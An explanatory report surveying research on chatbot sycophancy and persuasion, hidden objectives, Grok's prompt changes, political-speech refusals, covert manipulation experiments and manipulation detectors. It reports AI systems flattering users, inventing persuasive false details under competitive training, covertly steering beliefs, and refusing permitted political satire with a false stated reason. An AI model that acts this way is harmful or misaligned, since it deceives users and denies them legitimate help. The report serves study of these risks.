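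Conlon and Schwardmann also tested how such advice affects people. In March 2026, 1,510 Americans each made ten of the decisions, some alone and some after talking for about three minutes with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. On average, 62 per cent of the considerations the chatbot raised supported the participant's leaning. Yet after the conversations, the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions moved closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. If people had taken what the chatbot said at face value, their choices should have moved further apart, and 82 per cent of the 249 experts the researchers surveyed predicted that they would. In tasks with a right answer, people's answers also became more accurate, by 0.12 standard deviations.

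This is probably because even slanted replies contained useful information. Choices moved closer together when the chatbot raised more opposing arguments and stated more objective facts. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people who are used to flattering chatbots take the slant into account. Consistent with this, people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings than those who used it less.

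When the researchers instructed the chatbot to make participants feel confident in their choice, 77 per cent of the considerations it raised supported that choice, and the benefit nearly disappeared. The two groups ended up about as far apart as people who had not talked to a chatbot. In this experiment, sycophancy did harm by taking away help people would otherwise have received. The decisions were small and mostly impersonal, so someone who asks for advice about a quarrel or a medical worry may react differently.

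Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for it again. They clearly preferred GPT-5.2 to the older GPT-4o. User ratings can therefore reward quality as well as agreement, and companies may already be providing about as much flattery as people want.

This doesn't fully answer the worry about training on ratings. Conlon and Schwardmann created their more sycophantic chatbot with an instruction, and people may have found its constant support clumsy. Training on ratings would reinforce whatever form of agreement users like, and users in OpenAI's trial liked the model that resulted. Ratings also don't reliably fall when a chatbot says false things. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, people rated the chatbot that misled them slightly higher than the one that corrected them.

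### Competing for an audience

Many operators care less about ratings than about sales, votes or clicks. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, to compete for these. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. GPT-4o mini simulated an audience of 20 people with different biographies, each of whom read two competing messages and chose one.

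El and Zou used rejection fine-tuning, training the model on whichever message most of the audience preferred, together with the reasoning the model had written before it. In a second version, called text feedback, they also trained the model to predict what each audience member thought of the messages. They then used GPT-4o to check for false or harmful content in messages about products, candidates and stories not used in training. The table shows the results for text feedback. The trained model competed against the same model before training, so winning 50 per cent of contests would mean no improvement.

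| Task | Model | Contests won after training | Messages with false content, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales pitches | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Campaign statements | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Campaign statements | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media posts | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media posts | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

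The paper reports that disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose by 188.6 per cent after training, from fewer than 2 posts in 100 to about 5. The other increases were smaller, and Llama's social media posts became more accurate. Campaign statements also became somewhat more populist, with more talk of enemies attacking the country.

The false content could be minor. One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention. Another changed the death toll of a bombing in Pakistan from 78 to 80. Both models had been told to stay truthful.

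The simulated customers could not notice such errors because they saw only the two pitches, not the product description, so an invented detail that made a pitch more attractive could only help. Real customers might return the watch case or leave a bad review, but a developer would find out weeks later, if at all.

Competition may not explain every increase. Qwen's sales pitches won barely more often after training, yet its rate of false content still rose, so some of the change may come from training a model on its own writing. Training also made Llama's sales pitches more appealing to real people, who chose the trained model's pitch over the earlier version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 per cent, almost exactly the share it had won with the simulated audience.

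### What can be scored for accuracy

Training for accuracy needs a score too, and a program can supply one when the answer is known, as in mathematics and computer code. In one of Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks, people had to work out a taxpayer's bill from the tax rates, and a program can check the result. But a program can't score how much of the $3 someone chooses to send to a stranger, because the right amount depends on what that person values.

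Many questions fall between these cases. They have an answer, but finding it takes expert work or time. For example, *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) tested models on predicting scientific developments after April 2026, including the world's carbon dioxide emissions in 2027. All the models predicted that emissions would stay above the 2025 level, though by different amounts, and nobody can score those answers until the 2027 figures come out. Scientific reasoning is easier to test, but as the paper's title indicates, skill at it does not reliably carry over to forecasting.

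The table compares what it takes to get one score.

| What the score measures | Where it comes from | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | A user clicks a button | A second of the user's time |
| Appeal to a simulated audience | A language model chooses | A little computing |
| Persuasion | A person rates an opinion before and after | About nine minutes of conversation |
| A calculation with a known answer | A program compares the two | A little computing |
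| Quality of a long research report | A grader applies experts' criteria | More than 22 hours of work per task in LifeSearch, to write the criteria |
| A forecast | Someone checks what happened | Waiting for the event |

### Fast and slow feedback

Current training methods need very large numbers of scored examples. A commenter on Ben's LessWrong essay *Good AI epistemics as an offramp from the intelligence* argues that AI systems learn much less from each example than people do and make up for it by training on many more. They can therefore surpass people at games, mathematics and coding while lagging behind in philosophy and long-term strategy, where good feedback is scarce.

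By this argument, persuasion and flattery are among the skills with plentiful feedback. At the $20 an hour that Barnes assumed, the time people spent on the 56,283 conversations behind Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model would cost about $170,000. Clicks on a thumbs-up button cost a company almost nothing. If developers train on the scores they can get, models' ability to persuade and flatter will improve faster than their accuracy on open-ended questions. To prevent this, someone would have to pay for the slower feedback on whether answers to those questions are right.

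Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* adds that paying for good reasoning may not be enough. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it. If developers choose a slightly wrong measure of good reasoning, they could produce a system that is very well optimised for the wrong thing and not know how to detect the error. In an extreme case, Forethought warns, flawed methods might persuade people to hand the future to digital minds that they wrongly believe are conscious. It credits Wei Dai, who also predicted persuasion tools, with raising this concern.

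There is good evidence against the strongest version of the argument, that AI can't supply feedback about truth. Hackenburg and colleagues' study used a version of GPT-4o with web search as its fact-checker. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers, and it checked nearly half a million claims in about seven weeks. So a model could have caught many of the errors made by another in the same family, whose claims were wrong 38 per cent of the time. In the conspiracy experiments, the truth constraint, a one-sentence instruction, also removed about three quarters of GPT-4o's false claims.

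Checking whether individual factual claims are true is now fairly fast and cheap. A developer could use a fact-checker as a reward signal, or use it to reject inaccurate drafts before a reward model chooses among the rest. This might make the model only slightly less persuasive, since false claims did not seem to be what changed people's minds. Training Llama on persuasive conversations made its claims more accurate, so training for persuasion does not always reduce accuracy.

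A fact-checker still misses a lot. It can check a claim only against what someone has already established and published. It also makes errors, and a model trained to pass its checks may learn to make the errors it misses. Above all, it checks claims one at a time, so both reports on the Mill Street closure would pass. A developer would need to score the whole answer, which today usually means having experts decide, for each question, what a good answer must contain.

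## Who sets the objective, and whether users can see it

Companies choose the scores they train a chatbot to maximize, and operators write its system prompt. Governments, advertisers and researchers can also influence what it tells people. Users usually see only the answers, so they may not know whose objective the answers serve.

Suppose someone reads a chatbot's case for closing Mill Street to cars. The reader may have asked for it to prepare for a debate. Or the chatbot may belong to the town council, whose website explains that the chatbot is there to present the benefits of the closure. Or it may be a general assistant whose operator has secretly instructed it to favour the closure. The text could be identical in all three situations.

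| Situation | What the user knows | What the user can do | What the user can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open objective, chosen by the user | What they asked for | Ask for the other side, or change the request | Facts the system missed or left out |
| Open objective, set by someone else | Who wants to persuade them, and of what | Allow for the slant, look elsewhere or leave | The exact instructions, and any profile of the user |
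| Concealed objective | Only the answers | Compare answers across wordings, people or dates, if they suspect something | That anyone has set an objective at all |

Disclosing an AI's objective doesn't necessarily make it less persuasive. In Costello and colleagues' debunking experiments, telling participants that the AI would try to change their minds didn't clearly weaken its effect. But someone who knows the objective can take it into account when deciding whether to have the conversation and whose account to read next.

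### The owner: Grok

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions on his social network, X. In May 2025 it began inserting a political topic into answers to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that asked for a player's statistics. Grok supplied them and then discussed attacks on white farmers in South Africa.

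This went on for a few hours. xAI said that at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The change had bypassed the company's code review, according to a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). xAI had given a similar explanation for an incident in February (The Decoder, 2025).

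Users noticed the May change because the new instruction affected answers to questions that had nothing to do with South Africa. If it had affected only answers to questions about South Africa, users would have had little reason to suspect it.

xAI promised more checks on its employees. It also began to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing computer code, so that the public could review every change, according to IT-Online. Few companies did this. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), an assessment from November of that year, found no such openness at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta for their leading systems. Anthropic published the prompts for its own Claude apps, though without the descriptions of the tools Claude can use. Those prompts don't apply when another company builds a product on Claude, so that product's users can't learn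 its instructions from them.

In July 2025, Elon Musk, who heads the company that makes Grok, had one of its answers changed. A user had asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilization, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk objected and said he would "fix that by morning", according to WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025). The new answer was "low fertility rates", a concern of his own. Musk had announced the change publicly, but users who missed his post would have seen only the new answer.

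That month, xAI also instructed Grok to assume that some information from the media is biased (Fortune, 2025). Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon’s Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025) reports that the programmer Simon Willison found Grok checking Musk's posts before it answered controversial questions.

Grok also posted antisemitic comments and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI partly blamed a line in the system prompt about not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Willison couldn't find that line in the history of xAI's published prompts, so users who read them would not have seen it. He noted that xAI updated the collection by hand, and he recommended publishing each new prompt automatically.

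New York Times reporters tested how far the changes had moved Grok's politics. They asked Grok 41 political questions, using the system prompts from different dates to recreate earlier versions (The Decoder, *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*). By 11 July, its answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy, according to a passage quoted by FlowingData (2025). About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion. An owner can change a chatbot's political answers with a few sentences, but can't always control which way they move.

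In July 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed policy statement about companies that secretly train models to distort factual answers for ideological reasons. Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, considers the premise that companies do this speculative. The Grok episodes come fairly close to it, although xAI described changes to the system prompt, not to the model's training.

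### Governments and political criticism

A company may make its chatbot cautious in discussing a government because of a legal threat, a request from officials or its own guess about what would cause trouble. Users can't easily tell which of these is the reason, or even notice the caution.

The largest test of this is the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions on Facebook and its other platforms. Meta funds the Board through a trust but had no role in the study, which included one of Meta's models.

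In March 2026 the researchers sent ten models from six companies requests about ten places, with four targets in each place, such as a named leader or the government as a whole. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States have no such laws or hardly enforce them.

For every target, the researchers asked for a flyer for a protest and a satirical limerick. They also asked three yes-or-no questions, including whether there were good reasons to protest, and made two requests involving violence. They sent each request five times, in English and from Australia, where none of the restrictive laws apply. An automated classifier sorted the 13,524 responses into refusals and fulfilled requests, and its labels matched those of human reviewers for 97 per cent of a test sample.

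On average, the models refused 34 per cent of the requests for flyers and limericks about the restrictive places and 14 per cent of those about the permissive ones. Refusal rates varied widely between models, as the figures for eight of them show.

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
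| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Three of these models treated the two groups almost alike, so the gap is not inevitable in language models. Google's two models also behaved very differently from each other, which makes it hard to explain the results by company policy alone.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 made all five requested flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles, but refused all five against each of Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince and the king of Thailand. In one refusal, it wrote that it couldn't create a flyer critiquing Xi "or any other political leader". A user who asked only about Xi would have no reason to doubt this, and would have to request a flyer about a leader such as Trump to find out that it was false. The Oversight Board warns that the reasons models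 give for refusing don't reliably explain their behaviour.

Laws on criticism don't explain all the refusals. The same Claude model refused 47.5 per cent of requests about Taiwan, compared with an average of 7.5 per cent for the other four permissive places. Taiwan protects free speech, so these refusals may have more to do with its dispute with China.

Results from the yes-or-no questions were more mixed. When the models answered, they were more likely to recommend supporting a permissive government, but also more likely to say there were no good reasons to protest against a restrictive one. When they advised against protesting, they mentioned risk in their reasoning in 57 per cent of cases for restrictive places and 12 per cent for permissive ones. Protesting in Thailand can be dangerous, so that may be sensible advice for someone who lives there, but it is less helpful for someone planning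 a demonstration in Brisbane.

The study can't show that any government set an objective for these models. In *An Export We Don't Want*, Board member Nicolas Suzor writes only that the models are "somehow reflecting" the restrictions. The pattern could come from the training text, from post-training that discourages controversy, or from companies' worries about legal risk. The researchers tested the models without the system prompts and filters of a finished app, so a particular chatbot may behave differently.

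The companies could clear up some of this, but Meta declined to comment, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not respond to questions for Fortune's *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026). The Associated Press also received no immediate replies (Tang, 2026, *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*). The Oversight Board asked AI companies to disclose how they respond to government requests and to tell users when a legal restriction affects an answer. The Board's requests are not binding (The Next Web, *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are stifling political speech*).

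### State media in the training text

A government can also influence a model without contacting the company, by influencing the text the model is trained on. A study published in Nature in May 2026 found material from China's state-controlled media in CulturaX, an open collection of training text. According to Osmonbekov, Claude and GPT models could also reproduce distinctive phrases from such media, at rates from 3 per cent to nearly 10 per cent, which suggests that their training data included this material.

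To test the effect, the researchers took Llama 2, an older open model whose training data contained little or none of this material, and trained it further on 6,400 news items scripted by the Chinese state. Nearly 80 per cent of the time, its answers were then more favourable to Beijing than the original model's. After 64,000 items, it described China as democratic, while the original model described it as an autocracy.

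The researchers couldn't retrain the commercial models, so they asked them the same political questions in Chinese and in English. The Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in 84 per cent of comparisons for GPT-4o and 88.2 per cent for Claude Opus. This is weaker evidence, since Chinese and English texts differ in many ways besides state media. But the researchers found a similar pattern across 37 countries. Models tended to describe countries with less press freedom more favourably in the local language.

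Tang reports that the researchers found no evidence that governments had done this to influence chatbots, but that they expect some to try. The influence comes through the subject model, so it can occur even if the company's objective is to inform people accurately. Carlos Carrasco-Farré, a machine-learning researcher quoted by Tang, recommends that developers not treat thousands of copies of one state narrative as thousands of independent voices. A person who reads only one language would probably never discover the difference.

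### Advertisers

Advertising gives a chatbot's owner a reason to care what users buy. In January 2026, OpenAI said it would test ads in ChatGPT with American users on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan. It promised to label the ads, keep them separate from ChatGPT's answers, prevent them from influencing those answers, and keep conversations private from advertisers. The following month, Anthropic said Claude would remain free of ads.

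A labelled advertisement openly serves an objective set by someone else, and users have long experience with such advertisements. They can see the label, but they can't verify from a single conversation the promise that sponsorship doesn't affect the answers. A recommendation for a sponsor's running shoes looks the same whether or not the model chose them on their merits. Checking would require comparing many answers about the same products, with and without the sponsorship.

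Advertising income could still influence a company that keeps that promise. If the company earns more when people return often or ask about things to buy, it has a reason to include those behaviors in its measure of success.

### Researchers: the Zurich experiment

People who study persuasion sometimes conceal their objective. On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, users post an opinion and invite others to change it. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 comments there without telling anyone that an AI had written them. The forum's rules forbid undisclosed AI comments.

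Some of the AI-written comments used an invented identity, such as that of a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor. For some comments, the researchers first used another AI model to guess the recipient's age, gender and politics from their earlier posts. The moderators told the forum's users about the experiment in April 2025, and many were furious. In a draft paper, the researchers reported that the comments changed people's views three to six times as often as human comments did. After the protests, they decided not to publish the paper.

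The case doesn't fit neatly into any of the three situations. These users chose the objective themselves by openly asking people to change their minds. But they didn't know who was trying to persuade them or that the persuader's life story was made up. A survivor's account of an assault persuades partly because readers believe it happened, so concealing the source can mislead people even when they know the aim.

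### An experiment with hidden incentives

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) presents PUPPET, a study of what happens when a chatbot that gives everyday advice has a hidden incentive, meaning an objective its user doesn't know about. The paper begins with a taxonomy that separates whether an influence is manipulation from whether it is wrong.

In the taxonomy, the answer to the first question depends on how well the influence is hidden, whether it exploits a weakness, and how closely it is tailored to the individual. Someone can exploit a weakness through emotions such as fear or guilt, social pressure such as "everyone in your field is doing this", or attention, for instance by making one option the default. The answer to the second question depends mainly on who benefits, but also on how vulnerable the person is, whether they can undo the decision, and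 how much power the other side has over them.

The experiment covered five kinds of hidden incentive, each with a harmful and a prosocial version.

| Subject | Harmful version | Prosocial version |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Rely on the chatbot for emotional support | Seek support from people too |
| Work | Treat overwork as normal | Rest and be kinder to yourself |
| Privacy | Reveal unnecessary personal details | Share little and stay in control |
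| Spending | Choose sponsored or expensive options | Consider cheaper ones |
| Worldview | Adopt the views the chatbot prefers | Look at several perspectives |

The 1,035 participants, from the United States and the United Kingdom, each chose a question they might ask a chatbot, on a topic such as money, health or relationships. They rated a related statement, such as "AI can provide emotional support", from 0 to 100, then rated it again after a conversation of five to ten turns with GPT-4o.

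The researchers assigned participants to six conditions. In four of them, the system prompt gave GPT-4o a hidden incentive and told it to steer the user secretly. At each turn it could use one of three manipulative tactics drawn at random, or none. These four conditions varied whether the incentive was harmful or prosocial, and whether the chatbot received a profile of the participant that included their personality and moral values. In the other two conditions, one with a profile and one without, GPT-4o was told to give balanced pros and cons.

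| Condition | Average shift in belief |
|---|---|
| Harmful incentive, with profile | 10.4 points towards the incentive |
| Harmful incentive, no profile | 9.7 points towards the incentive |
| Prosocial incentive, with profile | 0.4 points (could be chance) |
| Prosocial incentive, no profile | 2.8 points (could be chance) |
| Neutral, both conditions together | 1.4 points |

The two prosocial shifts were small, and their direction is unclear. The paper describes them as away from the chatbot's aim, but its average of 5.8 points for all four hidden-incentive conditions fits only if they were towards it.

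The harmful chatbots moved people by nearly half a standard deviation, but this doesn't show that bad advice is more persuasive than good advice. Shen and colleagues point out that many participants probably agreed with the prosocial position already, so a chatbot arguing for it had little left to change. When Costello and colleagues chose undecided people, a chatbot moved them about equally far in either direction.

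The profiles added almost nothing, even though GPT-4o had instructions to use them to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise found that personal details made political arguments only slightly more persuasive. Anyone who can write a system prompt could therefore have produced most of the effect without collecting data about users.

An earlier experiment suggests that the tactics may not matter much either. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour and colleagues had people discuss financial and emotional decisions with an AI with a hidden objective. According to Shen and colleagues' summary, participants shifted towards harmful options, and a hidden objective alone was nearly as effective as one combined with explicit psychological strategies. If so, teaching people to recognise guilt trips and false urgency would give them limited protection,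 because a model with a hidden objective can just recommend one option more warmly than the others.

### What detectors miss

Software that flags manipulation could in principle warn users about objectives they can't see. Shen and colleagues had GPT-4o score all 1,035 conversations using methods from five earlier projects, then compared the scores with how far each participant's belief had moved in either direction.

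Only the general rating of the chatbot's persuasiveness was related to belief change, with a correlation of just 0.14. The scores for truthfulness, fairness, deception and manipulative tactics had correlations between −0.05 and 0.04. A filter built on them would flag many conversations that didn't change people's beliefs and miss others that had a large effect.

The detectors may still be good at recognising manipulative language, which is what their developers built them for. Belief change is also noisy, which makes it hard to predict. Participants' ratings moved up or down by an average of 15.7 points, far more than the average effect of any hidden incentive, so much of the movement had other causes.

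People can recognise a chatbot's hidden incentive when they know to look for one. Two trained annotators rated a small sample of conversations for how strongly the chatbot pursued such an incentive. Conversations in the hidden-incentive conditions averaged 4.5 out of 5, and those in the neutral conditions averaged 1.4. An ordinary user has no neutral version of their conversation to compare it with.

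### Predicting how far a belief will move

Shen and colleagues also asked four language models to read each conversation and predict the participant's final rating. This tests how well the models can predict an audience's response, which a persuasive system would need to do. An auditor could use the same predictions to look for harm.

| Model | Correlation with actual change | Average error |
|---|---|---|
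| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 14.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 16.6 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 15.9 points |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.38 | 15.6 points |

These correlations are much better than the detectors', but the errors are large. A guess that nobody would change their mind would have been off by 15.7 points on average. GPT-4o improved on that by less than 1.5 points, and two models did worse than the guess. The models also had each participant's starting rating, which helps by itself because someone who starts at 95 has little room to rise. Adding the participant's profile made little difference for most models.

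Shen and colleagues write in their abstract that models underestimate how far beliefs shift. GPT-4o underestimated the shift by 1.3 points on average, but Gemini overestimated it by 2.1 points and Llama by 2.8. The models' predictions were most accurate for conversations with a harmful incentive and a profile, where GPT-4o's correlation reached 0.54. Shen and colleagues suggest that the steering is easier to detect in those conversations. If so, an auditor would do worse when the steering is subtle.

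All of these models are now old, and newer ones may predict better. The experiment also covered only low-stakes questions, and its consent form mentioned "mild persuasive language", which may have made some participants wary. It measured beliefs only once, immediately after a single conversation with a chatbot that pursued its incentive throughout. A later field experiment, in which a chatbot covertly argued against people's political views for eight weeks, found a much smaller effect.

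## How much beliefs move in ordinary use

A chatbot with a hidden objective can change someone's beliefs about a subject only if the subject comes up. In most persuasion experiments it always does, because researchers pay people to discuss it for several minutes. These experiments measure how far a persuasive conversation moves a belief, but not how often such conversations happen when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. There was little direct evidence on how often they happen until November 2026.

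### AI against debaters and canvassers

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In three of their four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political.

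All the human persuaders except the members of the public competed for a top prize of £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, also chose the ten positions and were paid to research them for about eight hours.

| Human persuaders | Average shift towards their position | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
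| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

Forty-three of the debaters came back for about eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they made more factual claims, but they weren't reliably more persuasive, and the AI was still 4.1 points ahead.

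The gap closed when the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the AI was restricted, the difference between it and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from −1.7 to 1.6.

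The experiment limited length and speed together, so it can't show which matters more. Hackenburg and colleagues think the advantage comes from giving more information, since the unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Groups of persuaders who made more claims moved people further, as in the earlier research on training for persuasion. Participants were also poor at noticing false claims, and whether they thought a partner had made things up had almost no relation to the share of that partner's claims that were false.

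In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. After the conversation, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The ratio is imprecise because the confidence interval for the canvassers runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

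Most of these effects faded. The researchers contacted participants in the policy experiments again after five to ten months. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When participants in the donation experiment received a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they donated.

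### Voters and campaign advertisements

Election campaigns are a harder test, because many voters already have firm views about the candidates. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had people talk to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American election or the 2025 Canadian or Polish election. The effects were larger than those of typical video advertisements. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that, in the American experiment, about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. About a third of the effect that Lin and colleagues found lasted more than a month. But participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) says it is unclear whether the effects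 would occur in a real campaign.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models from 2025 on 19,145 people and compared some of them with campaign advertisements. Conversations with the models raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees reserved for state residents by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short advertisement. On the minimum wage, the figures were 13.6 and 5.9 points. The minimum wage comparison is weaker because the advertisement failed to play, so the researchers used an adjusted figure from an earlier study instead.

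In the same study, telling a model to use information didn't make it more persuasive overall. The instruction seemed to help Claude and Grok, but it cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. Supplying more facts therefore doesn't reliably make every model more persuasive, even if it explains much of AI's lead over people.

Advertisements have a large advantage over chatbots because people see them without choosing to. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, divide persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. They ran advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to talk to a political chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the offer, 73 (less than 1 per cent) sent the chatbot at least two messages.

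The researchers estimated that chatbots would cost $48 to $74 for each voter persuaded, compared with $100 for advertising. But they assumed that a conversation would work as well in real life as in a survey, while an advertisement would have only 1 per cent of its survey effect. The median expert they consulted expected an advertisement to keep 14 per cent of its effect. At that rate, advertising would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbots.

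A campaign has to find people and persuade them to start a conversation. The company behind a popular chatbot already has users, so it might avoid most of this work by slipping arguments into conversations they are having anyway.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chatbot service to test this. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2 or Claude Sonnet 5, could search the web and worked on phones. Registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota first used it for four weeks, so that they would get used to it and come to trust it. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups:

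- The covert group (1,422 people) used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue about universal basic income.
- The control group (1,106 people) used the chatbot without that instruction.
- The open group (632 people) also used the ordinary chatbot, but at the end of the eight weeks had one conversation with a chatbot that argued openly about universal basic income.

Universal basic income is a regular, unconditional payment from the government to everyone. The researchers expected opinions on it to be easy to change, because politicians seldom discuss it and it has supporters in both parties. It also fits naturally into conversations about jobs, money or automation.

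The chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against whatever view the participant had held at the start. It was to add one or two sentences to a relevant conversation, at most once, and otherwise not to raise the subject. These limits were meant to avoid irrelevant interruptions like those that had exposed the change to Grok. Participants could talk about anything, and received $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

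The chatbot had fewer chances to mention universal basic income than the researchers had expected. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen it do so. The researchers then added an economics story to the service's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on its home page, for all three groups. By the end, 60 per cent of the covert group had seen at least one mention.

The final survey had three questions about universal basic income, which the researchers combined into one index. The results below show movement towards the side the chatbot argued for, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

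| Outcome | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to universal basic income, in standard deviations | 0.034 (−0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.305 to 0.412) |
| Support for paying every adult citizen $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The covert effect on the index is about a tenth of the open one and barely distinguishable from zero. Velez and colleagues call it statistically significant because they had decided in advance to test only for movement in the direction the chatbot argued. A test for movement in either direction would put it right at the usual threshold for significance. The 1-point shift in support for the $1,500 payment can't be distinguished from zero.

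### What the exposed participants did

Many people in the covert group never received the message, which partly explains the group's average shift of 0.034 standard deviations. If only the 60 per cent who saw a mention moved, their average shift was 0.034 divided by 0.60, or about 0.057 standard deviations.

But the chatbot sometimes brought up universal basic income without arguing its assigned side, and only 44 per cent of the covert group had a conversation in which it argued that side. Among those who answered the final survey, being in the covert group raised the chance of such a conversation by 51 percentage points. Velez and colleagues used that figure to estimate a shift of 0.068, with a confidence interval from 0.000 to 0.136. Either way, the people who received the message moved less than a fifth as far as those who had the open conversation.

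People in the covert group had also read much less about universal basic income, a median of 54 words in a covert conversation compared with 212 in the open one. Most of those who saw the argument saw it only a few times over eight weeks, in the middle of a conversation about something else.

Timing probably matters too. Participants rated their views straight after the open conversation, while the covert arguments might have been weeks old. Among people who had a suitable opening in the 24 hours before the survey, the covert effect was 0.099 for the whole group and about 0.14 for those who received an argument, which is around two fifths of the open effect. People chose when to talk about money or work, so this comparison isn't randomised, but it suggests that the tenfold gap partly reflects how quickly the effect of a passing remark fades.

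### When people do discuss the subject

Before the main experiment, the researchers ran a shorter one on the same service. For about a week in July, they gave the chatbot hidden instructions to argue to half of the participants that social media benefits mental health, and to give the other half a balanced account. They then paid participants to discuss social media with it.

This time the effect was 0.168 standard deviations (0.095 to 0.240). Three weeks later, after the researchers had removed the instruction, it was still 0.101, about 60 per cent of the original. After nine weeks it was 0.03 and no longer detectable. The change in one belief lasted longer than the rest, and eight weeks after the first survey, people who had talked to the slanted chatbot were still somewhat less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful.

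Velez and colleagues treat this as similar to their open conversation because they had directed people to the topic. But the chatbot was instructed never to reveal its aim, and it still moved people about five times as far as the covert arguments about basic income did. The "covert" and "open" conditions in the main experiment therefore differ both in whether the chatbot hides its purpose and in how much it gets to say. The July result suggests that secrecy isn't the main obstacle. A chatbot with a hidden objective can be fairly persuasive if its user wants to talk about the subject.

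### Do survey experiments overstate the danger?

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate how much AI persuasion threatens democracies. Companies can't force their users into long political arguments, and if their AI systems argue more often or more forcefully, users may notice and leave.

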